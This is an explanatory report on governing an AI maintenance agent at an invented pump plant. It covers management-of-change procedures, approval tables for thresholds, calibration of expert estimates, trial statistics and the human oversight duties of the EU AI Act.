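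An AI agent could have a fault like the unlocked lever. Suppose the supplier includes a test mode in which the gate logs escalations without sending them. If the integrator mistakes this for an ordinary logging option and leaves it on, the gate will look active on every screen, but no engineer will get a message. The plant can find such a fault by sending a test case through the gate after every change and checking that it reaches the right person.

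### Management of change, step by step

In the United States, management of change is a legal duty for processes with large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals. Under 29 CFR 1910.119(l), which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces, employers must have written procedures for changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and for changes to facilities that affect a covered process. A "replacement in kind", such as a new bearing of the same specification, is exempt. The Environmental Protection Agency has a parallel rule, 40 CFR 68.75.

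Suppose the invented pump plant is under the OSHA rule, and the integrator wants to raise the half-life of technicians' notes from 30 to 90 days. The procedure would run like this:

1. The plant decides whether the rule applies. The new half-life is not a replacement in kind, because the agent will behave differently.
2. The integrator states the technical basis, such as records showing that good bearings last longer than the plant had assumed. A wish for fewer escalations would not explain why an old note deserves more trust.
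3. Reviewers assess the effect on safety and health. An assessment stored at 95% will now stay above the plant's 80% minimum for 22 days instead of 7, so they ask what could happen to a bearing in the extra 15 days.
4. They work out which operating procedures have to change.
5. They set the period for the change. If it is meant to cover one month of staff shortages, it needs an end date, and someone has to check that the half-life really goes back to 30 days.
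6. The people named in the plant's procedure authorise it.
7. Before the change takes effect, the plant informs and trains the operators, maintenance staff and contractors whose work it affects.
8. The plant updates its process safety information and operating procedures where the change has made them wrong.

The duty stays with the employer even when a supplier installs a new model overnight. The plant therefore needs a way to hold back updates until it has finished its own review, and it should put this in the purchase contract.

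### Whether a new threshold or prompt counts as a change

The rule is broadly worded, and official material suggests a broad reading. The US Department of Energy's *Management of Change* (2004), a handbook chapter, counts as a change any temporary or permanent alteration that could affect the control or integrity of a process, and its examples include control systems and process parameters. OSHA's *Examples of Changes that Should Be Considered for Inclusion*, training material on its website, lists computerised systems, process limits, and maintenance and inspection procedures. *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009), a memorandum from OSHA's director of enforcement programs, deals with changes in organisation and staffing that may affect a covered process.

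These documents deal with conventional plants, so the last column below is an inference from them and not an official ruling.

| Change to the pump agent | Nearest category | Does it probably count? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold for deferrals | Inspection procedures | Yes, because it determines which inspections go ahead without a person deciding |
| Half-life of technicians' notes | Inspection procedures | Yes, because it changes how soon someone has to look at a bearing again |
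| Prompt (the agent's standing written instructions) | Computerised systems | Yes, if it affects what the agent proposes; no, if it only changes the layout of a report |
| Model version | Computerised systems | Yes, because the new model may be wrong in different cases at the same stated confidence |
| Who receives escalations | Organisation and staffing | Yes, if the new person has different knowledge or authority |
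| Price limit on parts orders | None that clearly fits | Usually not, unless it could delay a part that the process needs to run safely |

When the pump agent defers an inspection, a plant could object only weakly that the agent just edits a schedule and sends no command to the process. Inspection procedures are on OSHA's list, and a missed inspection can end in a leak. The objection is stronger for an agent that only drafts reports.

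The volume of changes is a more serious objection. An integrator may adjust a prompt several times a week, and a full review of every edit would tempt people to skip the procedure or to call every edit a replacement in kind. Plants avoid this problem with temperatures and pressures. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 29 CFR 1910.119* requires them to document safe upper and lower limits and the consequences of exceeding them, and operators can normally adjust the process within those limits without a new review. A plant could likewise review a range for a half-life once and then allow changes within it. Whether OSHA would accept this for an AI agent is an open question.

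### Fixed rules and limited ranges in ClinGuard

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes such a scheme for hospitals. ClinGuard is a software layer that checks what an AI agent proposes when it coordinates care, such as arranging a patient's move to a nursing facility. Every setting belongs to one of two classes.

Invariants are the same everywhere, and changing one requires approval from the institution's governance body. There are five:

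- Every action that changes something passes through the gate.
- Every claim names its source.
- Unresolved uncertainty never leads to approval.
- The system records every verdict.
- Every workflow has a named owner and an escalation route.

Tunable settings can differ between departments. They include confidence thresholds, time limits, the risk level of each type of task, and which role reviews which kind of case. A safety and operations board must approve any change, and the software rejects any value outside the declared range.

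Wu and colleagues also describe how to choose a value. The system starts with a cautious default, such as a confidence threshold of 0.9, and records its verdicts without carrying out any action. Clinicians who did not design the workflow then judge a sample of cases, including extra cases near the threshold. The workflow's owner weighs missed errors against needless alerts and writes down the reason for the chosen value. The calibration has to start again whenever the model, workflow or set of policies changes.

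Before a changed rule goes live, the software runs it on stored cases to find which verdicts would change. Newly blocked cases need a review, and newly allowed ones need approval from a named person. The pump plant could easily copy this. If the integrator reran last year's proposals with a 90-day half-life, the maintenance engineer would get a list of the deferrals that would have gone through without a question, which is much easier to judge than the number 90.

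The evidence for ClinGuard is thin. It is a proof of concept that has not run in live care. It caught 91.1% of 1,000 deliberately inserted faults in one set of test records and 87.4% of 500 in another, but Wu and colleagues had derived the fault types from ClinGuard's own checks. It approved none of the 674 other test transactions, partly because the records lacked required documents. The tests therefore cannot show whether well-chosen thresholds would let the right actions through.

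The suggested sample is also too small for some uses. Wu and colleagues call a few hundred cases a working minimum, but the pump plant needs 1,496 for deferrals. Until the plant has that many, the engineer would have to approve every deferral.

### A table of approvals for the pump agent

Here is how the pump plant could apply the two classes. By now it has replaced its old deferral threshold of 90% with the 99.8% that its costs imply, and it has the record to support the new threshold. The plant, names and ranges are all invented.

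| Setting | Who proposes | Who approves | Permitted range | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps whose inspections the agent may never defer | Anyone on site | Safety engineer to add a pump; site manager as well to remove one | Fixed | A bearing failure, or a new use for the pump |
| What happens if nobody answers a deferral (the inspection goes ahead) | Maintenance engineer | Safety engineer and site manager | Fixed | An inspection that drops off the schedule while a case is waiting |
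| Confidence threshold for deferrals, now 99.8% | Maintenance engineer | Operations manager and safety engineer | 99.5% to 100% | A missed escalation, a new model, or new cost figures |
| Half-life of technicians' notes, now 30 days | Maintenance engineer | Whoever approves the inspection schedule | 15 to 45 days | New failure records, or a different bearing or grease |
| Minimum confidence for a stored assessment, now 80% | Maintenance engineer | Whoever approves the inspection schedule | 70% to 90% | The same events as for the half-life |
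| Price limit on parts orders, now €2,000 | Purchasing department | Operations manager | €500 to €5,000 | A late part, or a run of wrong orders |
| Time to answer an escalation, now two days | Maintenance engineer | Operations manager | 4 hours to 3 days | A late answer, or a new shift pattern |
| Prompt and model version | Supplier or integrator | Operations manager and safety engineer, after a trial in which the agent takes no action | No range; every version needs approval | Every new release |

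The supplier and the integrator can propose changes but cannot approve them. The IT department is not in the table because its job is to enforce the table's rules. IT gives edit rights only to the people who carry out approved changes, and compares the live values with the approved ones every night. At a small plant, one person may be both maintenance engineer and operations manager, in which case an engineer from another site could give the second approval.

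Settings that each stay within their permitted range can still combine to produce a result nobody intended. With today's values, an assessment stored at 95% stays usable for 7.4 days. Raising the half-life to 45 days extends that to 11.2 days, while lowering the minimum to 70% instead extends it to 13.2 days. Both changes are permitted, but together they extend it to 19.8 days. The plant should therefore also limit how long any stored assessment stays usable, for instance to 14 days, whatever the two settings are.

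In an emergency, any control-room operator should be able to suspend the agent's authority at once without approval, but restoring it should require a second person's approval. Making a threshold permanently stricter should also require approval, even when the change seems cautious, because it adds to the maintenance engineer's queue. Approvers should see the expected number of extra escalations before they sign.

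## What domain experts contribute to tuning, and where their judgement needs checking

The ranges in the pump plant's approval table are based on someone's estimates of costs and risks. Much of the knowledge behind those estimates is not in any database, and the people who have it can be badly wrong about the numbers.

### What the plant's records leave out

A maintenance database may record that pump 14 stopped for nine hours, but it probably won't record that the stop cost little because the tank downstream happened to be full. Process engineers and technicians know such facts from experience, and each fact affects a setting.

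| What experts know | Example from the pump plant | Setting it affects |
|---|---|---|
| What a stoppage costs on this line | €50,000 if the downstream tank is empty, €5,000 if it is full | Confidence threshold for deferrals |
| Which sensors drift | The temperature sensor on pump 9 reads low after each wash-down | Which readings the agent may rely on |
| Which faults are rare but severe | A seal on the solvent pump failed once in 20 years and started a fire | List of pumps whose inspections the agent may never defer |
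| How fast a condition can change | A worn bearing usually lasts weeks, but only hours once it loses its grease | Maximum age of a reading, time to answer an escalation |

The official records can also be out of date, as when a technician enters a new bearing days after fitting it. Another cause, according to TechTarget's *Connected workers are industrial AI's proving ground*, is that technicians may note a job on paper, in a text message or in a spreadsheet instead of in the official system.

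Some of the agent's inputs are estimates. Where a plant can't measure a quantity such as product concentration continuously, it often uses a soft sensor, a model that calculates the value from other readings. According to *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026), these estimates can drift after a change of feedstock or a repair, and correcting them with new samples, laboratory work and retraining can take hours or days. The paper proposes software that corrects the estimates sooner by reading shift logs and maintenance records, but it works only if operators wrote down what changed.

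### From an estimate to a live setting

To tune the pump agent, the plant can collect estimates, propose values, test them on past data, run the agent without authority to act, and then let it act within limits.

The plant should first ask its experts about costs and failures, not thresholds. An engineer asked to name a minimum confidence may well choose 90% or 95% because they are familiar round numbers, but can give a much better answer about what happened the last time a bearing seized. Asking about bad cases separately helps because the cost formula needs the average cost, not the typical one. If nine out of ten seized bearings cost €50,000 each, but the tenth also stops the next unit and costs €300,000, the average is €75,000.

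The maintenance engineer then turns the answers into proposed values. If an error costs €75,000 and a review costs €100, the confidence threshold for deferrals rises from 99.8% to 99.87%. If a bearing can fail within hours of losing its grease, yesterday's vibration reading is too old to support a deferral, whatever the agent's confidence.

Next, the integrator tests the proposed settings on plant history, using different years from those used to choose the values. The test should measure detection delay as well as accuracy. *Learning Unknown Interdependencies*, a 2026 paper on tracing faults through connected systems, reports the effect of raising the anomaly threshold from the 75th to the 97.5th percentile. Precision (the share of diagnoses that were right) and recall (the share of causes found) stayed fairly stable, but the delay before detection grew exponentially.

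However, if technicians always inspected the pumps on schedule, the historical records can't show what would have happened to a bearing without the inspection.

A trial in which the agent has no authority to act fills part of this gap. The agent records which inspections it would defer, and the technicians do them all anyway. ENEOS ran a similar trial for six months before its AI acted directly. In the pump plant, the technicians should note each bearing's condition before they grease or replace anything, because afterwards nobody can find out whether the bearing would have lasted. The engineer should also judge each case before seeing the agent's proposal, so that the proposal doesn't influence the judgement.

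In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) use expert judgements from a trial to set a threshold. In their system, one AI model writes an answer and another scores it. During the trial, the software picks one of several candidate thresholds at random for each task, and an expert judges the first answer that passes it. A statistical test then approves a candidate only when its results would be unlikely if its true error rate were at or above the organisation's limit. If the test approves no candidate, every task goes to a person.

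Suppose the limit on the error rate is 5% and the expert finds one error in 100 answers. If the true error rate were 5%, a result at least that good would occur about 4% of the time, so a single candidate would pass a test at the usual 5% level. But a plant that tries ten candidates has ten chances to approve a bad one by luck. If it divides the 5% equally among them, each must meet a level of 0.5%. Even 100 right answers out of 100 would then narrowly fail, because a candidate with a 5% error rate would get that score about 0.6% of the time.

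On a set of questions about financial reports, the share of tasks the system could handle alone rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as experts supplied more judgements. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, within the 5% limit. Simpler rules that relied on consistently high scores from the checking model either exceeded the limit or automated at most 1.3% of tasks.

Cho and Sun also prove that running the AI more often cannot replace the expert judgements. The number of judgements needed grows with the inverse square of the safety margin, which is the distance between the true error rate and the limit, so halving the margin requires about four times as many. Their guarantee holds only while the models stay the same and new tasks resemble those in the trial. The method has not been tested in a plant, where it may take weeks to find out which answer was right.

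In the last step, the plant releases the agent within narrow limits. The plant might first allow one-week deferrals only for pumps with a standby, then extend them to five weeks after technicians have checked the results.

### Expert settings and operator overrides in car-parts plants

Recent field research on agents mostly concerns other kinds of work. For example, *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) draws on interviews about software engineering with 16 practitioners at 12 companies, and reports a gap between what agents could do and what companies could verify well enough to put into use.

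Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, describe an industrial deployment in which domain experts configure an AI controller. All five work for the supplier, Liveline Technologies. Its system has controlled polymer processes at several automotive plants since 2023, using reinforcement learning rather than a language-model agent. For each product, the experts set two weights that determine what the controller learns to avoid:

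penalty = α × (predicted value − target)² + β if the prediction is outside the specification limits

The software adds up this penalty for every output it controls. Suppose a part should be 10.0 mm wide and may deviate by 0.2 mm. With α = 100, the first term is 4 at the limit and 4.41 at a deviation of 0.21 mm, just outside it. That small increase would do little to keep the controller within the limit. With β = 50, the total penalty at 0.21 mm is 54.41. Someone who knows what the customer does with a part that is too wide can judge whether 50 is enough.

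Gu and colleagues don't say whether these experts work for the plants or for Liveline. They report that each facility needs its own thresholds for retraining the models, because equipment age, material suppliers and surrounding conditions differ. The same criteria can be too sensitive at one plant and too lenient at another.

Before a new model goes live, the system tests it on past production runs, and 78% of retrained models pass. A conventional controller runs in parallel and takes over if the AI fails or proposes values outside its range, or if an operator overrides it. The AI improved a standard index of process stability by 28 to 45% over an uncontrolled baseline, but by only 10 to 25% over a well-tuned conventional controller. The company attributes no safety incidents to the AI. All these figures come from the company's own dashboards, without an outside audit.

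When the system chooses between candidate controllers, half the weight in its score goes to a penalty for departing from the operators' usual settings. At one plant, Liveline removed the penalty for six months. Operators then overrode 23% of the new controllers, although all of them met the technical requirements. The sample was only 15 controllers, and 23% doesn't match a whole number of them, since three would be 20% and four would be 27%.

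An override also doesn't prove that the AI was wrong. The operator may have known about a sticking valve or may have preferred the familiar setting. A penalty for unfamiliar settings reduces both kinds of override, but it can rule out a controller whose unfamiliar settings run the process better. The pump plant should therefore record the reason for each override and, later, whether the override was right.

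Reviewing overrides alone would miss mistakes nobody noticed. Some teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) deal with this by sending low-confidence cases to experts and also checking a random sample of high-confidence ones. The study covers agents in many kinds of business, and 74% of the teams surveyed relied on people to check results.

### How much a clean trial can prove

If an agent completes n independent actions without an error, its true error rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An agent with error rate p completes n actions without an error with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n.

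To claim an error rate below 0.2%, a plant therefore needs 1,500 consecutive automatic actions without an error, almost exactly the number Brom's formula gave. A single error raises the requirement to about 2,370 actions.

The actions also have to be independent. If 300 of the deferrals concern bearings from the same unusually good batch, they are weak evidence about the next batch. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for medical studies with more than 30 participants and adds that reviewers should ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. Similarly, a deferral by the pump agent counts as error-free only after someone has checked the bearing.

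Even 1,500 good deferrals provide little evidence about a severe fault that did not occur during the trial. If a certain seal failure happens once in 100 years of running a pump, a site with 50 pumps can expect one such failure every two years. A six-month trial would have a 78% chance of containing none, and the plant would have to wait about six years to be 95% sure of seeing at least one.

The plant has to rely partly on judgement for such faults. A process engineer may know how the seal fails, what warning it gives and what happened at another site. The integrator can use this knowledge to simulate the fault, and the safety engineer can decide to keep the pump off the agent's list. The plant can't directly check the estimate of once in 100 years, but it can check how well the same engineer estimates things with known answers.

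### Testing the experts

Roger Cooke's classical model is a formal way to check experts' judgement (Colson and Cooke, 2018, *Expert Elicitation*). Each expert gives three values for an unknown quantity: a low one, with a 5% chance that the truth is lower; a middle one; and a high one, with a 5% chance that the truth is higher. They do this both for the quantities the analysts want to know and for calibration questions, whose answers the analysts have or will soon get.

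To test their calibration, the pump plant's engineers could estimate what each of ten past stoppages at a sister site cost, since the accounts department has the real figures. General-knowledge questions would be unsuitable, because results on them don't predict how well people estimate in their own field.

If an engineer's ranges are sound, about one of the ten true costs should fall outside them. The chance that three or more fall outside is only 7%, falling to 1% for four or more and 0.2% for five or more. The full method's accuracy score is a related probability that also takes the middle values into account. The method multiplies this by a score for how narrow the ranges are, and the product determines the expert's weight. Experts below a cutoff for accuracy get no weight. Accuracy scores differ between experts by far more than narrowness scores do, so narrow ranges can't make up for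 poor accuracy.

One study using this method estimated how invasive species had affected the North American Great Lakes. Nine specialists answered 13 calibration questions, and their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion. The method gave all the weight to two of them. Their combined estimates scored 0.93 for accuracy, while weighting all nine specialists equally scored 0.04. But the same 13 questions were used to set the weights and to test the result, which favours the method's weighting over equal weighting.

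In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) used a fairer test on 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the experts' weights using 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted combination beat equal weights in 42 studies. About three quarters of the experts were so inaccurate that a standard statistical test would reject their stated ranges. An engineer whose confident ranges for the cost of a stoppage are wrong too often is therefore probably like most experts.

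To test whether the better experts had just been lucky, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel, 1,000 times. The real panel's average accuracy beat that of 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, when luck alone would be expected to produce that result in only two or three.

Cooke devised the method, so an independent test would be more convincing. The weights can also be unstable when there are few questions. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, seven experts could each receive anywhere from none to all of the weight, depending on which 13 questions the researchers used. A plant with three engineers and ten questions can identify someone who is badly overconfident, but it shouldn't rely on small differences between the engineers. In about a fifth of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, no expert was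 accurate enough to pass the usual test. A plant in that position needs more data or stricter limits rather than a better way to average its experts' answers.

### When shifts disagree

The day and night shifts may give different estimates because their work differs. Suppose a review costs €100 during the day, when the maintenance engineer is on site, and €400 at night, when someone has to come in. For an error of €50,000, the cost formula gives a threshold of 99.8% by day and 99.2% by night. Both estimates are right, and the plant can either use two thresholds or hold the night cases until morning.

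If experts disagree about the same fact, such as how long a bearing lasts after it loses its grease, averaging their answers can make the estimate worse. Cooke and colleagues give the example of one expert whose range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a range as narrow as the originals that neither expert believes. If the unit is days, the plant would plan for a failure on the sixth day when one expert expects it on the first.

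The plant should collect the estimates separately, so that the most senior person does not set the answer for everyone. It can then test both shifts on the same past cases. Seniority is a poor basis for choosing between their estimates. According to Colson and Cooke, a review of six expert panels found that experts' ratings of one another matched years of experience and publications, but not accuracy. The evidence for testing comes from panels of specialists, so it only indirectly supports testing shift crews.

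### Production targets and fear of blame

Even an engineer with accurate estimates may have reasons to ask for the wrong threshold. Salgado-Criado (2025) interviewed ten managers in Spain for *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how managers who oversee AI understand that job. The hour-long online interviews took place between March and May 2023. The managers worked for airlines, hotels, banks and retailers, and used AI for tasks such as setting prices and assessing risk. Salgado-Criado also interviewed a nuclear plant engineer and a cybersecurity specialist for comparison.

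The method was grounded theory, in which the researcher builds categories from what people say instead of testing a hypothesis. It produced five dimensions for designing oversight:

- How much the decisions matter, alone and in total, and whether anyone can reverse them.
- Which goals the system serves, and what happens when they conflict.
- How complex the system and the model are, including how fast conditions change.
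- Which skills the overseer needs, from knowledge of the business to independence and resistance to stress.
- How the company's culture affects behaviour, and who is accountable.

A retail manager described a pricing algorithm that maximised margins even when store managers needed to clear excess stock, so someone had to change the model. An operations manager who wants fewer inspections during a rush order faces a similar conflict between goals, but reducing inspections can lead to a fire.

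Salgado-Criado also claims that the deployers of an AI system will have to set and keep reassessing its acceptable operating ranges. This is an argument about how companies will apply the EU AI Act, not a finding from the interviews. The example is fairness in automated decisions, but the reasoning also applies to industrial plants, because a general rule can't specify how long a particular pump may go without an inspection.

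Salgado-Criado writes that companies often judge analysts by business results, that operational pressure can conflict with safety, and that a risk-averse company will probably have risk-averse overseers. A study with ten managers in service industries can suggest such effects but can't measure them.

A plant manager who is behind on output may want a lower threshold to postpone more inspections, while a maintenance engineer who expects blame for a seized bearing, but not for hundreds of needless reviews, may want a higher one.

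Approvers can check both requests by working out how much a wrong deferral would have to cost to justify each one. With a review at €100, lowering the deferral threshold to 99.5% makes sense only if a wrong deferral costs €20,000, and raising it to 99.9% makes sense only if it costs €100,000. If the agreed estimate is €50,000, whoever wants the change has to explain what is different. The estimate should be on file before anyone requests a change, or people can adjust it to fit the threshold they want.

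The plant can also record the date of each request and the production backlog at the time. If most requests to loosen a limit arrive in the last week of a quarter, they probably reflect production pressure rather than new knowledge about the bearings. The case for these checks rests on reasoning, not empirical evidence, and they work only if the second approver can refuse without being punished.

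### Keeping engineers in practice

Once the agent handles most deferrals, the maintenance engineer makes fewer of these decisions and may get worse at them. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study of alarm responses, notes that operators in highly automated plants spend long periods monitoring. Salgado-Criado describes how people examine a new system closely, then check it less as it proves reliable, and may end up relying on it too much. Neither study measures whether skills decline.

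Salgado-Criado suggests training overseers in simulators, as the nuclear industry does, using records of past events. Another suggestion is for the people who make decisions with the AI to sometimes swap roles with those who oversee it.

The pump plant could also give the engineer two deferral cases a week with the agent's proposal hidden, and compare the answers with what technicians later find. About 100 cases a year would be enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, but not from 90% to 87%. It is uncertain whether this practice preserves skill, but it would show whether the person who estimates the plant's costs and reviews its escalations can still judge a bearing's condition.

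## What law, official guidance and standards require of suppliers and plant operators

A plant that tests its engineers' estimates and records who approved each value is mostly following good practice rather than a law on AI. The EU AI Act sets detailed human oversight duties only for systems it classifies as high-risk, and the pump agent is probably not one of them. Official guidance covers many more agents but is not binding.

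### When an industrial agent is high-risk

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, distinguishes between a provider, which places an AI system on the market or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. The supplier of an industrial agent is normally the provider, and the plant operator is the deployer.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants, refineries and car factories are not on the list, so the pump agent at the invented chemical plant is not in this category, even if a leak there could kill people. The same agent might be covered if it worked at a water utility.

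The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, deals with such borderline cases. Its general part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Jones Day still expects enforcement authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI Act*, 2026).

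McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists the draft's three conditions for critical infrastructure. The system must be intended as a safety component, it must serve one of the listed sectors, and the authorities must have designated its user as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. An agent at a small waterworks without that status would not be high-risk under this heading, while an identical agent at a designated utility could be. The utility doesn't have to tell the supplier its status and can instead demand compliance with the high-risk rules in its purchasing documents.

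It is hard to say whether the pump agent would be a safety component at such a utility. The draft treats detecting maintenance needs as a safety function if neglecting them could directly compromise the infrastructure's physical integrity. That seems to describe the pump agent. But the draft's examples of systems that are not high-risk include a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines, where the existing safety systems keep working independently.

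The utility could use the same argument, because a separate safety instrumented system stops any pump with an overheating bearing. However, the argument holds only for faults which that system covers. A temperature limit will not detect a leaking seal on a chlorine pump running at a normal temperature. If the agent can defer the inspection that would have found the leak, no independent system protects against that fault.

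The draft's other examples don't follow one obvious rule. Software that monitors an electricity network's stability by looking for anomalies in grid data is high-risk, but patrol robots that only detect problems in a heating plant are not. A supplier therefore can't assume that an agent is exempt because it only monitors and reports.

The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks. The European Commission rejects this exemption for an AI system that controls fire alarms in a computing centre, because of its role in preventing direct damage. An agent that is a safety component will rarely qualify.

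*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, redefines "safety component". A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation or performance optimisation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

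A supplier therefore can't avoid the rules just by selling its agent as a way to save money. The amendment doesn't settle how direct the danger must be. For example, a bad deferral may injure someone only if the bearing fails and the safety instrumented system then fails too. The final guidelines may treat some of these cases differently, because the Commission published its draft before the amendment became law.

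An agent can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law requires an independent body to assess. The EU's pressure equipment law is on the list of relevant laws, so AI that prevents overpressure in a vessel could qualify. Scheduling software outside the equipment usually wouldn't.

Some industrial agents could be high-risk because of their effect on employees. Annex III includes AI that allocates tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates their performance. An agent that sends the nearest free technician to a pump is unlikely to be high-risk on this ground, but one that picks the technician with the fastest repair record could be, even if its decisions have no effect on safety.

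The chemical plant still has one duty under the Act, whether or not an agent is high-risk. Providers and deployers must take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with their systems. Since July 2026 the Act has specified that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

### Human oversight under Articles 14 and 26

If a designated water utility uses the pump agent and the agent is high-risk, Article 14 requires the supplier to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the agent's autonomy and the context of use. The supplier can build measures into the product, specify measures for the utility to carry out, or both. For example, the supplier could build in the gate and a stop function, and specify in the instructions that an engineer must approve every deferral for a pump with no standby.

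Article 14 also describes what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| Ability under Article 14 | What it could mean for the pump agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capabilities and limits, and spot malfunctions | The engineer knows which pump models the agent has little data on |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on AI output | The utility shows reviewers how many wrong proposals they have approved |
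| Interpret the output correctly | The engineer knows that 0.88 is the chance that the deferral is right, not the chance that the bearing is bad |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The engineer can put a deferred inspection back on the schedule |
| Interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state | Stopping the agent leaves every planned inspection on the technicians' list |

The Act sets no numerical requirements for these abilities. It doesn't specify whether the confidence threshold for deferral is 90% or 99.8%, or how many wrong proposals a reviewer may miss.

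Under Article 26, the utility has its own duties as deployer:

- It must use the agent according to the supplier's instructions.
- It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- Where it controls the input data, it must make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the agent's purpose.
- It must monitor the agent. If it has reason to think that normal use could create a serious risk, it must tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend use.
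- It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.
- Before it uses the agent at work, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

The utility should keep the logs for longer than six months, because it needs almost a year and a half of deferrals to support a 99.8% threshold.

The duty to give overseers authority could also be hard to meet in practice. An engineer who can refuse a deferral on screen, but whose manager complains about every refusal, has authority only formally. Article 26 does not explain how an inspector should distinguish formal from real authority, though the share of refusals that managers later reversed would be one indication.

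Both articles deal with the people who oversee the agent in use, but neither requires them to have any say over the threshold that determines which cases reach them. The utility could appoint a well-trained engineer with full power to override the agent and still let the integrator set the threshold so low that the engineer never receives a deferral. The utility could argue that the engineer can look up any deferral and reverse it. An authority could reply that oversight is not effective if it depends on someone searching through hundreds of actions without a prompt. The authority's argument is stronger, but the Act doesn't settle the point. Article 26 also lets deployers organise their own staff, so it doesn't determine whether the overseer should be a maintenance engineer, a control-room operator or a safety engineer.

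### Whether retuning a threshold makes the plant a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer or integrator takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that stays high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes so. Few utilities could easily take on these duties, which include risk management, technical documentation and an assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements.

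A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or changes the system's purpose. This definition does not mention thresholds, so the last column below is an inference.

| Change by the utility | Does it become the provider? |
|---|---|
| It changes the deferral threshold from 99.8% to 99.6%, within a range that the supplier assessed | Probably not, because the supplier foresaw the change |
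| It lowers the threshold to 90%, far outside that range | Possibly, if the agent no longer meets the accuracy or oversight requirements |
| It replaces the language model with one the supplier never assessed | Probably, if compliance is affected |
| It uses an agent sold for ordering parts to decide when technicians test a chlorine alarm | Probably, because the new purpose may make the agent high-risk |

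The range that the supplier documents can therefore matter more than the size of the change. Suppliers have mixed incentives, because a narrow range reduces their testing but leaves customers with more legal risk whenever they adjust the agent to local conditions. If a supplier assesses every threshold from 50% to 100%, it has to show that the agent still meets the requirements at 50%. A utility should ask for the assessed range before it signs a contract and compare it with the range in its own approval table.

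A small edit to a list can matter more than a large change to a threshold. If the utility removes the chlorine pumps from the list of equipment whose inspections the agent may never defer, the agent can now decide whether to defer inspections of equipment that can poison people, which may be a new purpose. No confidence value changes, so someone who reviews only changes to numbers would miss the edit.

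The European Union also clarified in July that the original supplier must give a new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the supplier had clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. A utility that turns an ordering agent into a safety tool could therefore have a provider's duties but no right under this article to the documents it needs to meet them.

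A company that supplies a model or other component for a high-risk agent must agree in writing with the agent's provider on the information, technical access and assistance the provider needs. The agreement could require notice of a new model version before it goes live, so that the plant has time to repeat its calibration tests. Breaching this duty can now lead to fines.

### Application dates after the July 2026 amendment

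The oversight duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The new EU rules for machinery |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components in water and electricity supply |
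| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as pressure equipment; deadline for AI requirements in the machinery rules |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for use by public authorities |

High-risk systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date, except those intended for public authorities, are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. The date of the first unit determines whether later units of the same type and model are exempt. If a supplier lawfully sells one agent to a utility in November 2027, it can still sell that type and model to other utilities in 2029 under the exemption, as long as the design stays the same.

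But few suppliers will leave an agent's design unchanged for years. Changing a half-life from 30 to 35 days probably wouldn't count as a significant change, but replacing the language model probably would, which gives suppliers a reason to postpone upgrades, including ones that would make an agent safer.

### Machinery with safety functions that learn

Machinery is still on the EU AI Act's list of regulated products, but in a section to which Articles 14, 25 and 26 do not directly apply. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

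EUROGIP, a French body that deals with occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that manufacturers should in principle avoid separate assessments of the AI component and the machine. It adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

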